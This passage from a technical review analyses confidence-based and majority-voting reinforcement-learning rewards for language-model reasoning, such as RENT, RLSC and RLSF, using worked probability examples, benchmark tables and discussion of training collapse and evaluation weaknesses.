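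The joint reward raises the share of "12" because it scores each trace separately, regardless of the eight chains that agree on "15". Chain A followed by "12" gets about twice the factor of any other chain followed by "15". If $\beta$ is below about 0.55, "12" becomes the more likely answer.

The conditional reward mainly removes answers that contradict the reasoning before them. The probability of one of the other eight chains followed by "12" falls from 0.040 to 0.002, while the probability of chain A followed by "12" rises only from 0.198 to 0.213. The share of "12" therefore falls, although the reward does not favor the more common answer. Chain A leads to its answer with probability 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the other chains, and a weaker penalty compounds this small difference. At $\beta=0.01$, "12" reaches a share of 94%, whether or not it is correct.

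The marginal reward multiplies the probability of every trace with the same answer by the same factor, so it strengthens the more common answer however the model reached it. If "15" were a common misconception, this would be the most harmful of the three rewards. Some methods use the marginal probability itself instead of its logarithm. EMPO, described by He and colleagues, rewards a trace by the share of sampled traces whose answers have the same meaning. With $\beta=1$, using the probability itself as the reward would lower the share of "12" to 0.156.

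### When the reward moves with the model

These calculations use fixed scores, but RENT and similar methods recompute the score from the current model as it changes. A trace that becomes more likely then also earns a higher reward. For the joint log-probability, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb E[\log p_\theta(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\parallel p)=(\beta-1)\,H(p_\theta)+\beta\,\mathbb E[\log p(y)],$$

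where $H(p_\theta)$ is the entropy over whole traces. At $\beta=1$ the entropy term disappears. What remains is highest when the model always writes the trace that was most likely before training, which is chain A followed by "12". The share of "12" then goes to 1 instead of stopping at 0.353. For $\beta$ above 1, a moving reward has the same solution as a fixed reward with $\beta-1$ in place of $\beta$.

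The same argument applies to the marginal reward, with answers in place of traces. At $\beta=1$, the share of "12" falls to zero.

With the conditional reward at $\beta=1$, the optimal model instead becomes certain of the likeliest answer after each chain. Every trace then scores $\log 1=0$, so the reward doesn't favour any chain over another, and the model doesn't learn to choose better ones. The share of "12" ends at 0.207, close to the 0.2 probability with which the model originally wrote chain A, and weakening the penalty further doesn't change it. Real training takes small steps and may stop before reaching this optimum, so it could still favour some chains along the way.

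### Dividing by length

Dividing the joint log-probability by the trace's length $T$ changes the fixed-reward solution to

$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\propto p(y)^{1+1/(\beta T)}.$$

For a 400-token trace and $\beta=1$, the exponent is 1.0025, so the probabilities barely change. GRPO compensates by dividing the scores by their standard deviation within the group.

Length normalisation can also change which answer gains share. Suppose chain A with its answer takes 10 tokens and each other chain with its answer takes 100. Chain A followed by "12" then averages −0.16 nats per token, and the other chains followed by "15" average −0.02. The normalised reward lowers the share of "12" from 0.238 to 0.217, whereas the unnormalised reward raised it to 0.353.

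### RENT against random rewards

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared RENT with several other rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran Intuitor's public code with RENT's batch size and number of epochs, and implemented a majority-voting reward themselves. They also tested a reward for putting the answer in the right format and a random reward of 0 or 1.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
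|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% | 50.2% |
| Random | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% | 52.8% |
| Format only | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% | 52.8% |
| Majority voting | 93.3% | 82.2% | 52.1% | 17.2% | 34.6% | 55.9% |
| Intuitor | 92.9% | 78.3% | 52.5% | 20.0% | 33.7% | 55.5% |
| RENT | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% | 57.7% |

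Random rewards raised average accuracy by 2.6 points, as much as the format reward did, so a gain of this size over the untrained model is not evidence that confidence is useful as a reward. RENT raised accuracy by 4.9 points more than random rewards did, which is better evidence.

RENT's lead over the other confidence rewards comes entirely from AIME, where it trained on the same 30 problems used for testing. On the other four benchmarks, RENT and majority voting both average about 65.5%, and Intuitor is about a point behind. This comparison gives little reason to prefer RENT's entropy reward over Intuitor's self-certainty reward or majority voting.

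GSM8K is the only one of these benchmarks with separate training and test questions. The same Qwen model gained almost nothing from RENT on GSM8K and did slightly worse than with the format reward. RENT beat the format reward on GSM8K for three of the six models that Prabhudesai and colleagues tested, but the difference was large only for the Mistral model, which scored 49.2% with RENT and 39.3% with the format reward. Across all five benchmarks, RENT did better than the format reward in 25 of 30 comparisons. These results are fairly strong evidence that confidence can help a model adapt to the questions it trains on, but weaker evidence that the improvement carries over to new questions.

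### RLSC and majority voting

Li and colleagues derive RLSC from majority voting, but the two methods optimise different things. They reason that voting selects the most likely output, so they propose to maximise the chance that two independent samples are identical:

$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)^2$$

In the paper's method, $y$ is the whole response. Majority voting compares only the answers, so the objective that matches it would be $\sum_a p(a\mid x)^2$. In the nine-chain example, two samples have the same answer with probability 0.637 but the same whole trace with probability only 0.112.

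The two objectives also train the model towards different answers. If training can change the probability of each trace separately, RLSC's objective makes any trace with a probability above 0.112 more likely. That includes chain A followed by "12", at 0.198, but none of the other chains followed by "15", at 0.095 each. The first update therefore already favours "12", while majority voting favours "15". Li and colleagues' motivation applies only if the model has one way of writing each answer, for example when it answers without reasoning.

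For long responses, RLSC may hardly reward confidence at all. Its smoothed loss weights the log-likelihood of each response by

$$p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)+\alpha,$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is a frozen copy of the model and $\alpha$ is a small constant, such as 0.1, that makes training more stable. A 400-token response with an average log-probability of −0.1 nats has a probability of about $4\times10^{-18}$. Its weight is therefore 0.1, and so is the weight of practically every other long response. Equal weights express no preference between responses. If the samples come from the same distribution that the loss uses, as in the published pseudo-code, the constant's expected contribution to the update is zero.

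Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 10 or 20 steps on AIME 2024, with 16 samples per question. They reported that its accuracy rose from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500 and from 10.7% to 32.4% on Minerva Math. On AIME, it solved 8 of 30 problems, up from 4. A 1.5-billion-parameter version improved from 35.6% to 62.4% on MATH500 but fell from 19.2% to 15.8% on GPQA.

Some of the gain may come from the model learning to respond properly to the test prompt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the untrained model often failed to function under their evaluation. They did not train with a random or format-only reward, either of which would have helped show how much of the gain comes from confidence. They noticed that the responses became shorter, but did not measure by how much.

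### RLSF and calibration

Van Niekerk and colleagues provide the main results for a reward based on answer confidence. Their method, RLSF, has two versions. One uses a separate reward model and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that predates GRPO. The other uses DPO to train directly on ranked pairs.

The Qwen model below has 7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Gemma 2 and Phi-2 are smaller. MultiArith contains arithmetic word problems, and ARC Easy contains elementary science questions.

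| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, PPO | Accuracy, DPO | Calibration error, untrained | Calibration error, PPO | Calibration error, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MultiArith | 79.4% | 78.1% | 71.6% | 20.8 | 18.4 | 25.1 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 53.7% | 58.6% | 50.7% | 42.9 | 41.9 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 2, MultiArith | 98.1% | 98.8% | 96.1% | 7.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 2, GSM8K | 85.6% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 12.2 | 12.5 | 17.4 |
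| Gemma 2, ARC Easy | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 16.1 | 5.1 | 18.8 |
| Phi-2, CSQA | 54.5% | 61.1% | 59.8% | 25.1 | 19.6 | 30.9 |

With PPO, accuracy rose or stayed the same in five of six cases, and calibration error fell in four. With DPO, accuracy fell in all four mathematics cases, and calibration error rose in five of six. Both versions use rankings by answer confidence, so the choice of which tokens to score does not by itself determine the effect on calibration.

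Rewarding confidence improved calibration most on ARC Easy because it can correct underconfidence, which made up most of Gemma's calibration error there. Gemma was right 97% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most about 3 points of the 16.1-point error.

On CSQA, the improvement came mainly from higher accuracy. If Phi-2 was overconfident throughout, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its calibration error. That sum is about 80% before training, 81% after PPO and 91% after DPO. On that assumption, PPO narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by about a fifth because the model was right more often. DPO widened the gap by making the model much more certain.

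Van Niekerk and colleagues also show a case in which PPO reduced misplaced confidence. Asked what one gains by thinking hard about a new subject, the model chose "fatigue" instead of "knowledge" both before and after training, but the probability of "fatigue" fell from 0.993 to 0.712. This is one selected example, and they acknowledge that RLSF may reinforce confident errors caused by missing knowledge.

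In RLSF with PPO, the original model computes the confidence scores before training starts, and PPO then optimises against a reward model that scores the whole response. The method therefore does not test an answer-token reward in isolation. The reward also does not automatically rise when the model in training becomes more confident in its answers, which may protect RLSF from the feedback that occurs when the confidence score changes with the model.

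The Qwen model's low starting accuracy is another reason for caution. Without training, it scored 32 points below the much smaller Gemma on GSM8K, which suggests that the prompt or the answer extraction lowered its score. Van Niekerk and colleagues did not train with a random reward or a whole-trace confidence reward. They did try an existing reward model trained on human preferences. It picked the better of two mathematical solutions 97% of the time, compared with 76% and 81% for their own reward models, but training with it lowered accuracy in all four mathematics cases.

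### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a majority-voting reward makes the model always give the answer that was most common at the start. The reward is 1 for a trace with the majority answer and 0 for any other. If the majority answer has total probability $q$, the ideal update changes it to

$$q'=\frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{q\,e^{1/\beta}+1-q}.$$

With $\beta=1$, three such updates take "15" from 0.762 to 0.897, 0.959 and 0.985.

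The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes some minimum amount of progress. Under these assumptions, the probability of the majority answer approaches 1, and the remaining gap eventually shrinks by at least a constant proportion at each step. Traces that lead to the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, so the eight chains in the example stay equally common.

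The KL penalty only slows this process, because in the proof it is measured from the current model at each step. If it were always measured from the original model, the probability of "15" would stop at 0.897.

He and colleagues tested the prediction by training on four MATH500 problems separately, sampling 1,024 traces at each step. The most common answer to each problem started at 7% to 15% of traces and reached 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps. Training can therefore make a model give the same answer almost every time, even if it first gave that answer in only one attempt out of fifteen, as long as no other answer was more common.

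For other intrinsic rewards, He and colleagues only sketch a proof. The sketch assumes that a more likely trace always earns a higher reward, which they acknowledge is not true of self-certainty. It is also not true of average log-probability when traces differ in length, as in the example of the 10-token and 100-token chains. The evidence that all intrinsic rewards sharpen the model's initial preferences is therefore mostly experimental.

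### How accuracy rises and then falls

In He and colleagues' main experiment, training with majority voting at first matched or beat training with correct answers on three mathematics competitions. The majority-voting reward then kept rising while accuracy fell. This reward also matched the reward based on correct answers less and less often.

Across five rewards, almost every tested setting of the sampling temperature, number of traces per problem, size of each update and KL penalty eventually made the model worse. With majority voting, 32 traces per problem led to collapse within 180 steps, while 8 traces kept training stable for a full pass through the data. A KL penalty with $\beta=0.005$ delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. With the most stable settings combined, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

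The five rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What it scores | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | How often the answer occurs | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Self-certainty | Average over the whole trace | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Probability, as in RLSC | Product over the whole trace | Responses became too short |
| Log-probability | Average over the whole trace | Responses became repetitive |
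| Negative token entropy, as in RENT | Average over the whole trace | Responses became repetitive |

The probability reward favours short responses because it is a product of token probabilities, so each extra token usually lowers it. He et al. suggest that dividing by length would probably reduce this problem. The average log-probability in the next row makes this correction, but training on it led to repetition instead, because predictable filler raises the average.

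Self-certainty was the most stable of the whole-trace rewards. Changing the number of traces or the size of the updates had little effect on it, but accuracy also improved little over the run. He et al. describe collapse as inevitable for all intrinsic rewards. The evidence for this is weaker for self-certainty, which had not collapsed after one pass through the data.

He et al. include RLSF in their overview of methods, but none of the five rewards they tested in training was an answer-token reward. Majority voting also ignores the wording of the reasoning, but it rewards how often an answer appears across traces rather than the model's certainty at the end of one trace. Its slower decline therefore doesn't show that RLSF or CRew would be equally stable. Prabhudesai et al. didn't include an answer-token reward in their comparison either.

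### Why short runs can look better

Training on a small set of questions seems to prevent collapse. He et al. trained with majority voting for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Accuracy remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the reward stopped tracking correctness with 512 or more. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without otherwise changing much.

This may explain some of the success of RENT and RLSC. RENT's largest improvement over competing methods came from training on 30 AIME problems, and RLSC trained on the same 30 problems for at most 20 steps. Majority voting was the only reward He et al. tested on small sets, so the same limit may not hold for whole-trace rewards.

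Accuracy can also improve when the reward is wrong. He et al. selected 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always incorrect, and training on those answers still improved accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Together with the gains from random rewards, this suggests that some of the early improvement has little to do with whether confidence tracks correctness on the training questions.

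He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, using average log-probability as the training signal. On 22 problems, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. Its most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

They then trained the model on six other problems where the highest-scoring trace was usually wrong, and it learned to solve two problems outside that set. Direct training had corrected the same two earlier, so confidence was probably already higher for their right answers. Two problems chosen this way are weak evidence of general improvement.

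Whether and when training collapses also depends on the starting model. With majority voting, an untuned Llama model collapsed by step 40 and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by step 200. A version of that Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 remained stable throughout the run. He et al. propose using the number of steps before collapse to predict how well a model will learn from correct answers.

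In one direct comparison, asking the model for a verdict worked better than scoring the trace. He and colleagues trained Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on Countdown puzzles, rewarding each model for solutions it judged correct. Both models ended with higher accuracy than when the reward was average log-probability. The verdicts became less reliable around step 200, then recovered. Checking an arithmetic expression is much easier than finding one, so the result may not carry over to proofs or science questions. CORE-PO also relies on the model's verdicts, training on P(True) for both the reasoning and the answer.

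### Rewarding the probability of a known answer

A known correct answer prevents the model from earning a reward by committing to an arbitrary one. Kwiatkowski and colleagues use almost the same formula as a conditional answer reward, but replace the model's own answer with the reference answer $a^*$:

$$R=\log p_\theta(a^*\mid r,x)$$

The reward is high only if the reasoning makes the correct answer likely. If the model assigns nearly all its probability to a wrong answer, $p_\theta(a^*\mid r,x)$ approaches zero and the reward becomes strongly negative.

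In the nine-chain example, the effect of training now depends on which answer is correct. Suppose training reweights the chains with $\beta=1$ and leaves the answer probabilities after each chain unchanged. The share of "12" rises to 0.832 if "12" is correct and falls to 0.052 if "15" is correct. With the model's own answer in the formula, the share was 0.215 in either case.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also train the model directly to raise the probability of the correct answer after the sampled reasoning, as in ordinary supervised training. They tested the log-probability and the plain probability as rewards. The plain probability equals the average correctness reward the model would get if it sampled many answers after the same reasoning, so it gives the same signal with less noise.

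The table gives accuracy with greedy decoding for 3-billion-parameter models, averaged over two training runs. DeepScaleR is a larger set of mathematics problems.

| Model and dataset | Untrained | Correctness reward | Probability reward | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 17.1% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| Qwen, MATH | 21.2% | 55.9% | 56.5% | 56.8% |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1% | 28.6% | 31.8% | 32.4% |
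| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0% | 38.3% | 38.7% | 37.9% |

All three rewards use correct answers, and they perform similarly when the model chooses the most likely tokens. The log-probability reward does worse when the model samples its answer at temperature 1, with Llama's accuracy on MATH at 34.7%, compared with 41.4% for each of the other two.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that the logarithm encourages the model to keep some probability on every plausible answer. Raising the correct answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 adds as much reward as raising it from 0.5 to 1, because both changes double it. With a plain probability reward, the first change would add only 0.01. The logarithm therefore heavily penalizes confident errors, whereas an intrinsic reward can give them nearly the highest possible score.

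Training can nearly eliminate a model's reasoning even when the reference answer is known. When the reference answers were long proofs, the log-probability reward shortened Llama's reasoning from 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting. The model then predicted the proofs about as well as one trained on them without reasoning. Before training, the reference answer tended to be less probable after longer reasoning, which may have pushed the model towards shorter reasoning. Penalties for short reasoning or for drifting from the original model prevented this shortening but made performance worse.

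In *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the reference answer to reward individual steps. They measure the average log-probability per token of the correct answer after each step, and reward the step by how much it raises that value above the previous high. If the values are −2.0 before reasoning and −1.5, −1.8 and −0.4 after three steps, the rewards are 0.5, 0 and 1.1. The model therefore can't get extra reward by lowering the probability and then restoring it. Progressive confidence shaping also measures progress towards a known answer, but at fixed points in the trace.

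Despite the word "intrinsic" in the title, the method requires correct answers because, according to the paper, using the model's generated answer instead would measure self-consistency, not progress towards the correct answer. In the experiments that trained 3-billion-parameter models, the full method beat GRPO with a correctness reward on all eight benchmarks, by 2.2 to 11 points on the four text benchmarks. Each result comes from one training run, and the method also includes supervised training on the model's own correct solutions, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the step reward.
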